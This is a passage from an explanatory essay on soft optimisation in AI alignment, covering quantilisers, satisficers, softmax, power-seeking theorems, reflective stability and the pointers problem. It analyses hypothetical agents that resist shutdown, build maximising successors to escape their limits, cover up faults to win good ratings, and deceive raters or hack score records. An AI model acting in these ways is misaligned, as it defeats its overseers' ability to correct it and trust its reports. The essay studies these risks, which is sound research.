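| Softmax, $\beta = 1$ | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 0.7% | 67% |
| Softmax, $\beta = 10$ | 81% | 69% | 49% | 67% |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 67% |

Softening changes which utility functions lead to survival, but the average chance of survival stays at two-thirds. This is true of any rule that depends only on the utilities and not on what the outcomes are, because across the six orders each outcome takes each value equally often. If 1,000 outcomes required an agent to stay on and one was shutdown, an agent following such a rule would choose shutdown once in 1,001 times on average, however soft the rule was.

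The theorem covers softmax, satisficers, best-of-$n$ with uniform draws, and quantilisers with a uniform base distribution. Turner and Tadepalli also prove it for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, provided the larger set contains the right number of relabelled copies of the smaller one. An agent that combines such rules has the same tendency, for example if it tosses a coin to decide whether to satisfice or use softmax.

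A rule that always picks the ghost is not retargetable, and neither is a training method that can't find the alternatives. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game in which a player explores rooms and collects treasure. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, so no choice of reward can make it seek anything outside. An algorithm that explores better could learn to collect either a key in the first room or a sword further on, depending on which earns more reward, so swapping their rewards would redirect it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, and so produce stronger tendencies to seek power.

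A soft optimiser tends to seek power and resist shutdown only if it chooses between outcomes rather than individual actions. If Pac-Man presses buttons at random, he soon dies. If he instead picks a final outcome at random and competently brings it about, he usually has to survive the ghost first. Incompetence can therefore prevent an agent from gaining power, but it also makes the agent useless.

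### How much does the count show?

The theorem counts rearrangements of a utility function, but developers don't choose an AI's goal at random from such a list. Thorstad makes this objection to the 2021 version of the theorem and expects much of his criticism to apply to its successors. In one of his examples, an agent values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, so it shuts itself down. Many rearrangements of those values would make it stay on, but the agent acts on the values it has. To predict what a real agent will do, we need to know which goals its training is likely to produce.

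Thorstad also proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so designers could control an agent by adding enough of these states. If a sensible agent would see the states as much the same, we can infer little about its preferences from the number of states. This objection succeeds against any argument that infers a probability from the number of states alone, because a modeller can always divide shutdown into more states. But it gives no reason to expect an agent to accept shutdown when it would lose something it values.

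His other main complaint is that resisting shutdown is much less extreme than permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent that cared enough about its operators' wishes could likewise accept shutdown, even if that set back its other goals. But this depends on what the agent values rather than on how softly it optimises.

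With soft rules, comparisons between pairs of outcome sets don't always give an overall ranking. One reader of the 2022 paper noticed that "most utility functions favour $B$ over $A$" can be circular. Suppose a rule picks among three sets of outcomes with probabilities of 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, and three rearrangements rotate these probabilities among the sets. The first set can then be likelier than the second in two of the three cases, the second likelier than the third in two, and the third likelier than the first in two. The reader later reported that this can't happen with rules whose probabilities are always 0 or 1.

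Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that anyone will build a dangerous power-seeking AI. They also couldn't see how to apply the main theorem to some partially observable environments with infinitely many states.

Turner's doubts later became much stronger. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he called both power-seeking papers irrelevant counting arguments. He also wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours towards such theorems because he had accepted that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximise reward. He quoted an example from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope about a neural network that learns four-digit addition. Nearly all the functions that fit its training problems give wrong answers to new ones, so a simple count would predict that the network fails on new problems, but in practice such networks generalise.

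Turner was mainly arguing against the idea that ordinary language-model training will produce schemers, meaning AIs that pretend to share people's goals while planning to gain power. He was more worried about people deliberately turning AIs into agents and giving them large projects. When a reader asked about training AIs for a very long time to achieve outcomes in many settings, he agreed that this could be a very bad idea, though he didn't think it would lead to disaster by default.

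The addition network example is a strong reason not to treat the theorem as a forecast of what AIs will want. Dai's point doesn't need one, because he starts from an agent whose goal already makes staying on much better than being shut down. For such an agent, a rule that softens choices using only the scores gives little protection unless it is too soft to be useful.

### A base distribution that accepts shutdown

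Turner suggested that designers might avoid the tendency to seek power by using decision rules with a built-in bias towards harmless behaviour, such as imitation. An imitator copies the behaviour in its training data, so a new utility function won't change what it does. A quantiliser gets some of the same bias from its base distribution. But Turner conjectured that the theorem would still hold for quantilisers whose base distribution gives power-seeking options enough probability, so a designer wants a base distribution that makes those options very unlikely.

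Suppose the trusted source complies with 99.9% of shutdown orders. At $q = 0.01$, the cap on the probability ratio means that a quantiliser resists with probability at most

$$\frac{0.001}{0.01} = 10\%.$$

It reaches this limit if every resisting plan scores higher than every complying plan. Resisting plans then make up a tenth of the top 1%, and complying plans make up the rest. The table compares this agent with others that use the same base distribution, assuming that all resisting plans have the same score and all complying plans have the same lower score.

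| Rule | Chance of resisting, gap of 20 | Chance of resisting, gap of 200 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trusted source | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Quantiliser, $q = 0.1$ | 1% | 1% |
| Quantiliser, $q = 0.01$ | 10% | 10% |
| Quantiliser, $q = 0.001$ | 100% | 100% |
| Softmax, $\beta = 10$ | 0.7% | 99.9998% |
| Softmax, $\beta = 1$ | 99.9998% | almost 100% |
| Argmax | 100% | 100% |

Softmax at $\beta = 10$ looks safer than the quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ when the gap is 20, but it gives almost no protection when the gap is 200. The quantiliser's figures don't depend on the gap, which matters because the gap between staying on and stopping might be enormous for Dai's superintelligence.

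The protection comes from the base distribution, and the cap only limits how much of that protection the quantiliser can lose. If the base distribution were uniform over 1,000 outcomes, one of which was shutdown, an agent sampling directly from it would resist shutdown 99.9% of the time. A quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ would sample only from the ten outcomes it ranked highest, so it would always resist if shutdown ranked below them.

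Even a 10% chance of resisting may be far too high. If an agent receives ten shutdown orders and each carries an independent 10% risk, the chance that it resists at least once is about 65%. A single act of resistance could be too many if it disables the switch for good. If a refusal changes nothing, operators can repeat the order, and the chance that the agent refuses three times in a row is one in a thousand.

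It is also unclear where a source with a 99.9% record would come from. Nobody switches people off, so the designer would have to use a similar case, such as employees whose manager tells them to stop work on a project. An imitator that treated shutdown as death might instead copy how people respond to threats to their lives, which they resist far more often than once in a thousand times. The record also has to cover ways of preventing the order from being given. Employees who always stop when told to may still hide bad news that would have led their manager to cancel the project, and an agent that imitates them could learn to do the same.

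## Would a soft optimiser stay soft?

All of these protections depend on the agent continuing to use its soft rule. An agent that can edit its own code, or build another agent to do its work, might follow the rule and still hand control to a hard maximiser.

Yudkowsky distinguishes reflective consistency from reflective stability. A decision rule is reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it would approve of continuing to use it and of building successors that use it. The rule is reflectively stable if the agent would also reject other rules. According to Arbital, satisficing is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because a satisficer would approve of building another satisficer but might approve equally of building a maximiser.

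Hard maximisers do better on this test. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function. Such an agent has no reason to adopt a different goal, because its future self would then do worse by the standard it uses now. But if its current utility function is a flawed proxy, the agent will preserve the flaw too.

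### From satisficer to maximiser

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong made the best-known argument against satisficers in a short post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011). Its main step is an inequality. If agent $A$ has the utility function $U$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid A \text{ maximises}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid A \text{ satisfices}],$$

because a satisficer sometimes passes over the best option. (Armstrong makes an exception for cases where other agents punish maximisers.) So if a satisficer has a plan that meets its threshold, it can also meet the threshold by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the plan to its new self. For an agent that can rewrite itself, the rewriting might be simpler than the plan. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

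Several readers objected that a satisficer has no reason to change if it can already meet its threshold. They were right that the inequality shows only that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to a satisficer, which is less than the title claims. But another reader found a case where a satisficer has to change to meet its threshold. Sally is a satisficer who needs an expected nine paperclips. She plays a game in which she gets eight if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, she can take nine, or refuse them and get ten. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would take the nine, so she expects only 8.5. As a maximiser she would refuse the nine and expect 9 overall, so she rewrites herself as one.

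The example depends on Sally judging each offer separately. If she could commit to a complete strategy before the toss, refusing the nine would meet her target and she wouldn't need to rewrite anything. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer would act like a maximiser anyway. That is true in this game, where only one strategy meets her target, but if several did, she could still choose among them in her old way.

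In 2015 Armstrong instead described the real problem as undefined behaviour, and Yudkowsky's version of the argument depends only on that. Suppose a satisficer needs a plan with at least a 0.95 chance of producing a pink car. It has a 0.96 chance if it paints the car itself and a 0.9999 chance if it builds a maximiser to do it. Both plans meet the threshold, and the rule doesn't determine which one the satisficer chooses.

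### Capped scores and maximising helpers

One reader of Armstrong's post suggested building the limit into the score, for instance by giving the agent 1 if it gets enough paperclips and 0 otherwise. This makes things worse, because the agent now maximises the capped score, and the cap doesn't limit how certain of success it will try to be. In the pink-car case, it strictly prefers the 0.9999 plan, whereas the satisficer was indifferent.

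Forbidding the agent to edit its own code doesn't solve the problem either, because it could build a maximising helper instead. The helper might keep gathering resources long after the satisficer had reached its target. *Embedded Agency* treats building a successor and staying the same over time as versions of one problem, since an agent's future self is another part of the world that its present actions affect.

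The helper doesn't have to be a complete agent. Even a thermostat pushes part of the world towards a particular state, so it's hard to separate ordinary tools from dangerous optimisers. Yudkowsky also points out that at many steps in an agent's thinking, taking the highest-ranking option would be as easy as taking a random good one. In the thousand-plan example, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 has 101 acceptable plans. If it picks one at random, it takes the corrupt plan about 1% of the time, but if it adds a step to sort them and takes the top one, it takes the corrupt plan every time while still meeting the threshold.

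### Small tolerances can add up

An agent that settles for slightly less than the best can also change for the worse without becoming a maximiser. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies an agent whose initial policy is worth at most $\varepsilon$ less than the best one available. The agent receives between 0 and 1 point at each step and discounts later points by a factor of $\gamma$ per step, so the most it can expect from any moment onwards is $1/(1-\gamma)$.

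Suppose that the agent's policy includes a change to its own code that will cost it $\delta$ from step $t$ onwards. At the start, that loss counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$, and the agent can tolerate it if this is no more than $\varepsilon$. By step $t$, the expected loss can therefore be as large as

$$\min\left\{\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right\}.$$

The first term grows exponentially with time. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent can plan to become completely useless after about 690 steps. It then loses all 100 points it could have earned from that moment on, but discounted back to the start, those points are worth only 0.1. Designers often add a discount only because long-range planning takes too much computation, and this loss would matter a great deal to them. It wouldn't matter to someone who really cared that little about the future.

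Tětek and colleagues found no such decay in agents that maximise perfectly but have slightly wrong goals, beliefs or discount rates. If a maximiser's utility function is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, its loss stays within $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ at every step, because it has no reason to become worse. This result supports hard maximisation only if the score is nearly right about everything, and in the thousand-plan example the score is wrong about one plan by 1,100 points.

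The result for tolerant agents is also a worst case. It assumes that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that nobody can correct it. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would decline this badly. They suggest that an agent that can reason explicitly about its own imprecision might be more reluctant to modify itself, but they leave the question open.

### How rare is building a maximiser?

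Taylor's answer to the satisficer argument, as MIRI put it when announcing her paper, is that maximising can be a very effective way to satisfice but isn't necessarily an effective way to quantilise. A quantiliser draws its plans from the base distribution. If the trusted source behind that distribution would almost never hand a decision to a maximiser, the quantiliser will rarely do so either, however well the maximiser would score.

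How rarely depends on the numbers. Suppose that one in a million of the source's plans builds a maximiser. With $q = 0.01$, the cap allows the quantiliser to choose such a plan at most once in 10,000 decisions. Over 1,000 independent decisions, the chance that it does so at least once is then up to

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{1{,}000} \approx 9.5\%.$$

The table gives the same calculation for other sources. The results are upper limits, which the agent reaches if building a maximiser ranks above all its other options.

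| Share of the source's plans that build a maximiser | Chance per decision, $q = 0.01$ | Chance over 1,000 decisions |
|---|---:|---:|
| One in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.01% |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| One in 10,000 | 1% | 99.996% |
| One in 100 | 100% | 100% |

A 9.5% chance is high for an event that may need to happen only once. To reduce it to 1%, the designer would need a source that builds maximisers in about one in ten million of its plans, and it would be very hard to verify a rate that low. The calculation also treats building a maximiser as a single choice. If the agent builds one over many steps and quantilises each step separately, the ratios multiply and the cap no longer holds for the whole sequence.

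*Embedded Agency* suggests that quantilisation may not "tile", meaning that the agent's successors may not also be quantilisers, because the agent has no special reason to preserve its own algorithm. Taylor's reply is consistent with this. Suppose that 1% of the source's plans build a maximiser and another 1% build a new quantiliser. The maximiser plans score highest, followed by the quantiliser plans. An agent with $q = 0.01$ will always build the maximiser, and one with $q = 0.02$ will build it half the time. The agent's softness gives it no preference for soft successors, so any caution about building agents has to come from its source.

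Gillen conceded that quantilisers aren't always reflectively stable and might create a maximiser. His best guess at a remedy was to use Turner's measure of power to penalise any policy that gains much more power than people expect the quantiliser to have. A quantiliser would be less likely than a maximiser to exploit flaws in this measure. But the measure would have to count power held by a successor, or the agent could avoid the penalty by building one.

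### Appel's stable quantiliser

A commenter on Gillen's proposal replied that quantilisers could be stable, and that Alex Appel had work on this that would soon be public. It had appeared by May 2023 as *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* (Appel, 2023).

Appel starts from the standard objection to agents that choose at random. Under an ordinary utility function, a random mixture of plans has the average value of the plans in it, so it can be the best choice only if all of them are tied for best. An agent that sometimes takes a worse plan can improve by dropping that plan from the mixture. A clever enough agent that can rewrite itself will notice this and stop choosing at random.

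Appel's solution is to change the goal. The agent has a whole set of possible utility functions, and it judges each distribution over plans by whichever function in the set gives the lowest expected value. Appel calls this kind of goal an infrafunction. For a quantiliser, the set contains every utility function $u$ that satisfies

$$\sum_a p(a)\,|s(a) - u(a)| \le \varepsilon.$$

In other words, the agent believes that its score is wrong in ways it can never correct, and knows only that the average error under the base distribution is at most $\varepsilon$. The value of a rule $\pi$ in the worst case is then

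$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[s] - \varepsilon \max_a \frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)},$$

which is the adversary's best move from Taylor's analysis again.

A small example shows why this agent keeps its randomness. Suppose there are two plans, each with a base probability of one half, that score 10 and 9, and let $\varepsilon = 1$. If the agent always takes the first plan, the probability ratio is 2 and the guaranteed value is $10 - 2 = 8$. If it tosses a coin to choose between them, the ratio is 1 and the guaranteed value is $9.5 - 1 = 8.5$. Removing the lower-scoring plan would therefore leave the agent half a point worse off by its own standard.

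The agent's best rule depends on what it knows about the error. If it knows a limit on the root-mean-square error instead of the average error, its best rule makes a plan's probability rise linearly with its score above some threshold, as in the pessimistic sampling method of Huang and colleagues. If it knows a limit on the largest error, its best rule is argmax over the plans that the source could produce. This agrees with Tětek and colleagues' finding that maximising is fairly safe when the score is nearly right everywhere.

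Appel didn't know what kind of uncertainty would make an agent use softmax. A standard property of KL divergence gives one answer. Softmax at temperature $\beta$ is the best response if the agent believes that its hidden cost $c$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{c/\beta}\right] \le 1.$$

Under this belief, a plan with a base probability of one in a million can do at most $\beta \ln 1{,}000{,}000$ points of hidden harm, or about 138 points at $\beta = 10$. Under the quantiliser's belief with $\varepsilon = 1$, the same plan can do up to a million points of hidden harm. So a softmax agent can also have a reason to stay soft, but only if it assumes that rare disasters are fairly mild.

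Appel's main result on stability is that, after any sequence of events, the agent can update its goal in a specific way, and pursuing the updated goal does at least as well, by the agent's original standard, as pursuing any other goal. The agent therefore never has a reason to swap its infrafunction for an ordinary utility function.

The update depends, awkwardly, on what the agent would have done if events had gone differently. Suppose there are two possible utility functions and a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the first function gets 10 points and the second gets none, whatever the agent does. If it lands tails, the agent can give 4 points to either function. Before the toss, the best policy is to give them to the second function, because the first already does well if the coin lands heads. But an agent that saw tails and ignored the heads case would treat the two functions alike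 and choose between them at random, which cuts the guaranteed value from 2 to 1. To stay consistent, the agent has to keep a record of how well each function would have done in situations that never arose.

### What the stability proof takes for granted

One reader of Appel's post thought that the assumed limit on the error hid most of the difficulty. If the limit holds, even an ordinary quantiliser over complete policies is stable in the sense that matters for safety, because a policy that builds a harmful optimiser has a large error and so must be very rare under the base distribution. For example, if a maximiser would do a million points of unscored harm and $\varepsilon = 1$, policies that build one can make up at most a millionth of the base distribution. The test of Taylor's reply above used the same figure, so the proof assumes the rarity that the reply depends on.

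The same reader doubted that keeping a goal unchanged was the right test. People need to know whether the agent will follow a plan that gets around its softness, such as by building an optimiser that doesn't choose at random. Such plans are more likely on hard tasks, because creating a new optimiser is often the natural way to do them. A simple model of which policies are likely won't clearly separate the ones that create optimisers from the rest, and these may then make up most of the top-scoring region.

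Another participant imagined a base distribution taken from human behaviour. People can't edit their own source code, so the distribution wouldn't include the plan "stop being a quantiliser", though it could include "build a successor". The first reader answered that nobody could show that a source is safe without running it many times and so sampling its most dangerous behaviour. That seems too pessimistic for ordinary human behaviour, which is already well recorded, but it does apply to a trained imitator.

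The reader suggested drawing simple, cautious boundaries around familiar situations and having the agent assume that things could be much worse beyond them. Such boundaries might be easy to learn from a few examples. But an agent that builds optimisers has to consider what they will do, so it would need to apply the boundaries to everything that happens in the world. This would give it a reason to stop people from doing anything unfamiliar.

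### The "other-izer" problem

In Arbital's *Other-izing*, Yudkowsky had earlier posed the general problem of finding a new rule that would suit an agent with limited computing power and be reflectively stable. Maximising fails the first requirement because no real agent can calculate the expected utility of every possible action. Satisficing takes less computation but can be wasteful. With a threshold of 0.95, an agent that has a policy worth 0.98 could switch to a worthless one about 3% of the time and still meet the threshold. A "meliorising" agent, which replaces its current policy only with a better one, avoids this waste. But it isn't reflectively stable either, because becoming a maximiser might be an improvement.

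Yudkowsky also wants the rule to have an adjustable degree of mildness that would also apply to anything the agent builds. Building an equally mild agent could count as mild, but building a maximiser shouldn't, even if it takes hardly any effort, as when a clever but lazy person builds an AI to do their work. The measure of mildness would have to include the optimisation done by everything the agent sets in motion, so an agent limited to two bits of optimisation would break its limit by starting a program that used ten.

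Part of the difficulty is that an agent has to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict in detail. *Embedded Agency* describes two ways this can go wrong. An agent that trusts its successor because it trusts its own reasoning runs into logical contradictions. An agent that trusts its successor for no reason may put a task off forever, always expecting to do it later. The proofs that avoided both problems covered only limited rules, such as satisficing. They showed that a satisficer can approve of a similar successor, but they didn't show that it would reject a maximiser.

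Appel's agent meets more of the requirements, because it has a reason to keep its goal and $\varepsilon$ sets how soft it is. But in the theorem, the agent finds the exact best policy in an environment it already understands, which a bounded agent can't do. The aspiration-based agents developed by Heitzig and colleagues need less computation. If they built a maximising helper, it would normally overshoot their target, but they could still hit the target on average by building one occasionally. LessWrong's page on satisficers describes the other-izer problem as open.

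### When developers fix the rule

Much of this worry doesn't apply to best-of-$n$ sampling as developers use it now, because a separate program picks the answer and the language model can't change $n$. Yudkowsky allows for such cases, accepting that a mild agent will stay mild if all its thinking runs on fixed, known algorithms that never maximise, and if it doesn't build anything more complicated than a pocket calculator.

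Few useful agents meet the second condition. Suppose a company asks a language model to plan its deliveries, and the developers use best-of-16. All sixteen answers may contain a program that searches for the cheapest possible schedule. Best-of-16 selects softly among the programs, but the selected program then picks a schedule by argmax. If its cost formula omits the drivers' need for rest, the schedule will probably leave out their breaks. Programmers often write such programs, so they aren't rare in a base distribution of human plans.

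This example is fairly harmless because the program can choose only among delivery schedules, and somebody will probably notice the missing breaks. The danger grows if the agent can start programs that act more widely, such as other AI agents with access to money or computers. A fixed rule limits only how the agent picks its output, so a program it picks can still optimise hard once someone runs it.

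Developers can also keep the rule fixed only as long as the agent can't influence them or their code. Tětek and colleagues list several indirect routes to self-modification, including manipulating the operator, exploiting bugs and influencing the development of later AIs. A developer who lets an agent write the software that samples its answers or trains its successor gives it a direct route.

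## Does softness help if the goal refers to the wrong thing?

A quantiliser that stays soft, with a sensible $q$ and a trustworthy source of plans, still ranks those plans by a score. If the score measures ratings but the designer wanted good outcomes, the agent will favour plans that get good ratings. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that such mix-ups are hard to avoid, because people's values refer to things in their models of the world.

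### The pointers problem

People infer most of what they care about and never observe it directly. A parent wants a child to be happy, for example, and not just to look happy. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) represents a person as an agent who ranks actions $a$ by

$$\mathbb{E}_H[u(X) \mid a].$$

The variables $X$ are the things in the person's model of the world, such as trees, cars and other people's feelings, and the $H$ shows that the expectation uses that model. The person may never learn the true values of these variables. In a later review of his own post, Wentworth imagined paying someone to engrave a plaque with our names and launch it out of the solar system. We would want our names to be on it, even though we might never find out whether they were.

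An AI with a better model of the world may describe it with different variables, $Y$. To help the person, the AI needs a function $f$ that picks out whatever in $Y$ corresponds to $X$, so it can aim for a high $u(f(Y))$. The pointers problem is to find $f$ and to say what "corresponds" means.

In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds a genocide is taking place in an obscure country, but the person usually doesn't notice because the pictures don't draw attention to it. When a news photograph shows mass graves, the person ranks that world low, and the AI may conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news. The person's rankings are sincere, but they reflect the person's estimate of each world rather than what is actually happening in it.

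The AI could ask people to rank its actions instead of pictures, but they would then have to predict what each action would do. Some actions might not fit their model of the world at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted a medieval farmer's. Learning values from people's behaviour leaves gaps too. Most of us never affect the happiness of strangers we will never meet, so our choices don't reveal how much we value it.

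People sometimes value things that don't exist. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do. Trees are easier because they form a pattern that recurs in many places, and an observer can learn about other trees by examining one. Even an AI with a very different model of the world therefore has reason to recognise them. But training could still lead an AI that has the concept of a tree to pursue pictures of trees.

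A reviewer of Wentworth's post compared the problem to De Blanc's earlier "ontological crises", in which an agent changes its model of the world and has to work out what its old goal means in the new one. The reviewer's solution assigns a reward $r$ to each state of a fixed, loosely specified model of the things the agent values. Every detailed theory the agent considers must include a map $\iota$ from its own states $x$ to the states of the loose model, and the reward is then $r(\iota(x))$. An agent that discovers molecules can therefore go on valuing trees. This explains how an agent can keep its goal while it learns, but someone still has to extract the loose model from a person and put it into the AI.

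### Two ways for a proxy to be wrong

In the thousand-plan example, the proxy was exactly right about 999 plans and badly wrong about one. A proxy that refers to the wrong thing can be wrong about nearly every plan.

Suppose that an agent spends ten hours a week maintaining a factory, and that managers rate it by how few faults they can see. Each plan divides the ten hours between repairing faults and covering them up, which is quicker. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the rating equal the hours spent covering up and the true value equal the hours spent on repairs:

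$$v(a) = 10 - s(a).$$

This example again has 1,000 equally likely plans, with ratings spread evenly from 0 to 10. A quantiliser has an expected true value of $5q$. The table compares the two examples.

| Setting | One corrupt plan: true value | Factory: rating | Factory: true value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $q = 1$ (imitation) | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| $q = 0.45$ | 5.5 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| $q = 0.1$ | −0.6 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
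| $q = 0.01$ | −91 | 9.95 | 0.05 |
| Argmax | −1,000 | 10 | 0 |

When only one plan is corrupt, some optimisation helps but too much is disastrous. In the factory example, any optimisation makes things worse, so the best setting is $q = 1$, which ignores the rating.

The cap on the probability ratio still limits the loss. The factory's rating ranks the plans exactly backwards, so the quantiliser picks from the worst fraction $q$ of them, and no rule with the same cap could do worse. At $q = 0.9$ it scores only half a point less than imitation. But no value of $q$ does better than imitation. If the designer replaced the rating with a count of hours spent on repairs, even argmax would score 10.

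Gillen's method of setting $q$ from the proxy's average error gives the right answer here if the designer can measure repairs. The average absolute error is 5, so the guaranteed value is

$$10 - 5q - \frac{5}{q},$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. However, a designer who has only the managers' ratings to check against will find no error at all, and the same method will recommend argmax. Collecting more ratings won't help, because every one of them overlooks the hidden faults. More testing does help with the corrupt plan, which would appear in a random sample of 5,000 plans more than 99% of the time.

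Real ratings are rarely this bad. *Why Agent Foundations?* (Wentworth, 2022) observes that things that look good to people in everyday life usually are good, with exceptions such as food arranged for Instagram, which can be impractical to eat and taste mediocre. In a factory whose staff are bad at hiding faults, the ratings would mostly track repairs, and a successful cover-up would be a rare error, like the corrupt plan. If the agent drew its plans from a source that was good at hiding faults, the same rating system could rank nearly all of them backwards.

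### Can uncertainty make up for a poor target?

*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) makes the best case for softness. It argues that a bounded task doesn't need a full account of human values, because uncertainty is easier to learn than those values. An agent that avoids outcomes unlike the demonstrations it learned from would also avoid terrible outcomes that nobody had thought to list.

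Turner and Baker asked how a designer could choose a quantiliser's settings so that most of its plans produced real diamonds. Gillen answered that if the error in the agent's beliefs about value were bounded, the agent would get as many diamonds as the designer's knowledge of how to measure them allowed. That seems right, but if the designer's test can't tell diamonds from glass, a well-chosen $q$ won't make the agent prefer diamonds.

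Greater uncertainty about unfamiliar situations won't help in the factory either. The demonstrations would include plenty of covered-up faults that the managers had rated highly, so the agent would be confident about the plans it should avoid. Gillen's argument works better when someone can check the outcome independently. For example, a proof checker can verify a mathematical proof even if the proof persuades nobody, and a laboratory can repeat an experiment. Such tasks still need a pointer, but its target is much easier to identify than human happiness.

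### When the agent learns its goal from feedback

A commenter on Gillen's post described how letting an agent learn a better target from people could also go wrong. If the agent treats the right answer about values as a fact about the world, and its feedback as evidence of that fact, it may work out which part of the world produces the feedback and optimise that. An agent trained on human ratings could end up deceiving the raters or hacking the computer that records their scores. It would then have much the same motive as Turner's evaluation-child.

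*Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that controls its own evidence. It wants to give people what they prefer, but doesn't know whether that is cake or death. It could find an honest guard and ask. It could also write "cake" or "death" on the ground, whichever is easier for it to provide, and treat the writing as the truth about what people prefer.

Suppose the agent thinks the two answers are equally likely, and would score 1 for satisfying a preference for death but only 0.6 for satisfying one for cake. Asking has an expected score of 0.8, while writing "death" scores 1. An argmax agent that accepts either kind of evidence will write "death". A quantiliser will rarely write it if its trusted source rarely would, but it will still rank writing "death" above asking.

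Gillen replied to an earlier version of this worry that his agent doesn't learn its goal while it is running. Its distribution over utility functions stays fixed, so the agent can't become more certain that it has found the true one and therefore gains nothing by influencing later feedback. But if the developers built the distribution from the factory managers' ratings, keeping it fixed would preserve the mistake, and later complaints about hidden faults wouldn't change what the agent was trying to do.

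Other designs keep updating the agent's goals. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes a brain-like AI in which one learning algorithm continually learns about the world and makes plans, while another continually adjusts the AI's desires. Such an AI can learn from a complaint, but its designers have to expect the learning process to game their specification in some way they hadn't thought of. A fixed goal avoids that risk but has to be good enough from the start.

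### Quantilising the search for a safe source

In 2018 Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, suggested using softness to protect the learning process. A quantiliser is only as safe as its base distribution, and the designer may not know which distributions are safe. The agent could learn this from human feedback, but it would have to search for a distribution that fits the feedback, and a hard search might find one that only appears safe. So Demski would quantilise that search too. This requires a base distribution over base distributions, which also has to be safe, so the problem repeats at the next level.

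Demski called the idea recursive quantilisation. The agent starts with very broad beliefs about which distributions might be safe, so at first it barely optimises and mostly asks people questions, choosing those that would settle the most important ambiguities. To keep the number of levels manageable, it learns a single notion that applies at every level, something like the human sense that a way of doing things is "fishy".

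The idea came from a conversation with Lawrence Chan about "going meta". If an AI can't learn human values directly, people might teach it how to learn them by labelling examples of other people's behaviour with the values it expresses. Chan was mostly suspicious of this strategy, and Demski wasn't very hopeful about his own version either.

Demski's main concern was that people would struggle to give useful feedback above the lowest levels. They can judge a plan. At the next level, they have to judge whether a distribution contains only plans that the score evaluates correctly. To do that, they have to look at typical and unusual plans and check that the code that generates them isn't itself pursuing a bad goal. Above that, they have to judge distributions over distributions. Demski thought this would need a massive advance in tools for understanding AI systems.

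One reader hoped that higher levels would involve fewer concepts and so be easier to learn. Another pointed out that, on a simple count, the number of possibilities grows exponentially with each level. A list of 1,000 plans has about $10^{301}$ subsets, and the number of collections of those subsets is 2 to the power of that number.

Demski later made the idea more precise in *Recursive Quantilizers II*. People supply an initial base distribution over question-answering systems and a way of scoring them, and the agent quantilises. It then asks one of the resulting systems for a better base distribution and another, drawn independently, for a better way of scoring. It quantilises again with these, and repeats the process until another round changes nothing. The first round takes human feedback literally, but later rounds can reinterpret it based on what people probably meant.

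By the end of the post, Demski doubted that quantilisers were the right starting point. Each round of quantilising can raise a probability of catastrophe $c$ to $c/q$. Suppose $c$ starts at one in a million, $q = 0.1$, and each round passes its risk on to the next. After six rounds, the bound reaches 100% and no longer limits the risk. Better scores might make each round safer than the last. If each round carried at most half the risk of the previous one, the total could never exceed twice the first round's risk. But Demski didn't know how to show that the scores would improve fast enough, and the systems would have to judge that risk themselves.

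His other concern was that many systems might be just as coherent as the intended one but have different values. Suppose that one in a million of the systems in the base distribution has the intended values, and ten in a million have other coherent values that would lead to catastrophe. Finding the intended kind requires a $q$ of about one in a million, which makes $c/q$ equal to 10, a useless limit on a probability. Most of the selection for the right values therefore has to come from the base distribution.

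Demski suggested starting from a system that is already good and sampling only small changes to it. Catastrophic systems would then need to be rare only among those similar to the starting one. But changing just one answer, about what score to use in the next round, could still make later rounds go badly wrong. One reader preferred to have the AI use a safe, simple policy except in a list of approved situations, which would grow as people gained confidence. This is less ambitious, but it doesn't require anyone to judge distributions over distributions.

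### Would an exact target remove the need for softness?

Wentworth would rather fix the target than weaken the search. He argues in *Why Agent Foundations?* that Goodhart's law isn't inevitable, because some mathematical definitions, which he calls "True Names", hold up under any amount of optimisation.

His example is an electronic device that might leak secrets through radio signals. Suppose that engineers design it so that the signals have zero correlation with the secrets. A clever spy may still learn something. If a secret $X$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the signal is $R = X^2$, the correlation is zero, but the signal reveals whether the secret is 0. Wentworth would instead require zero mutual information:

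$$I(X; R) = \sum_{x,r} P(x,r) \ln \frac{P(x,r)}{P(x)\,P(r)}.$$

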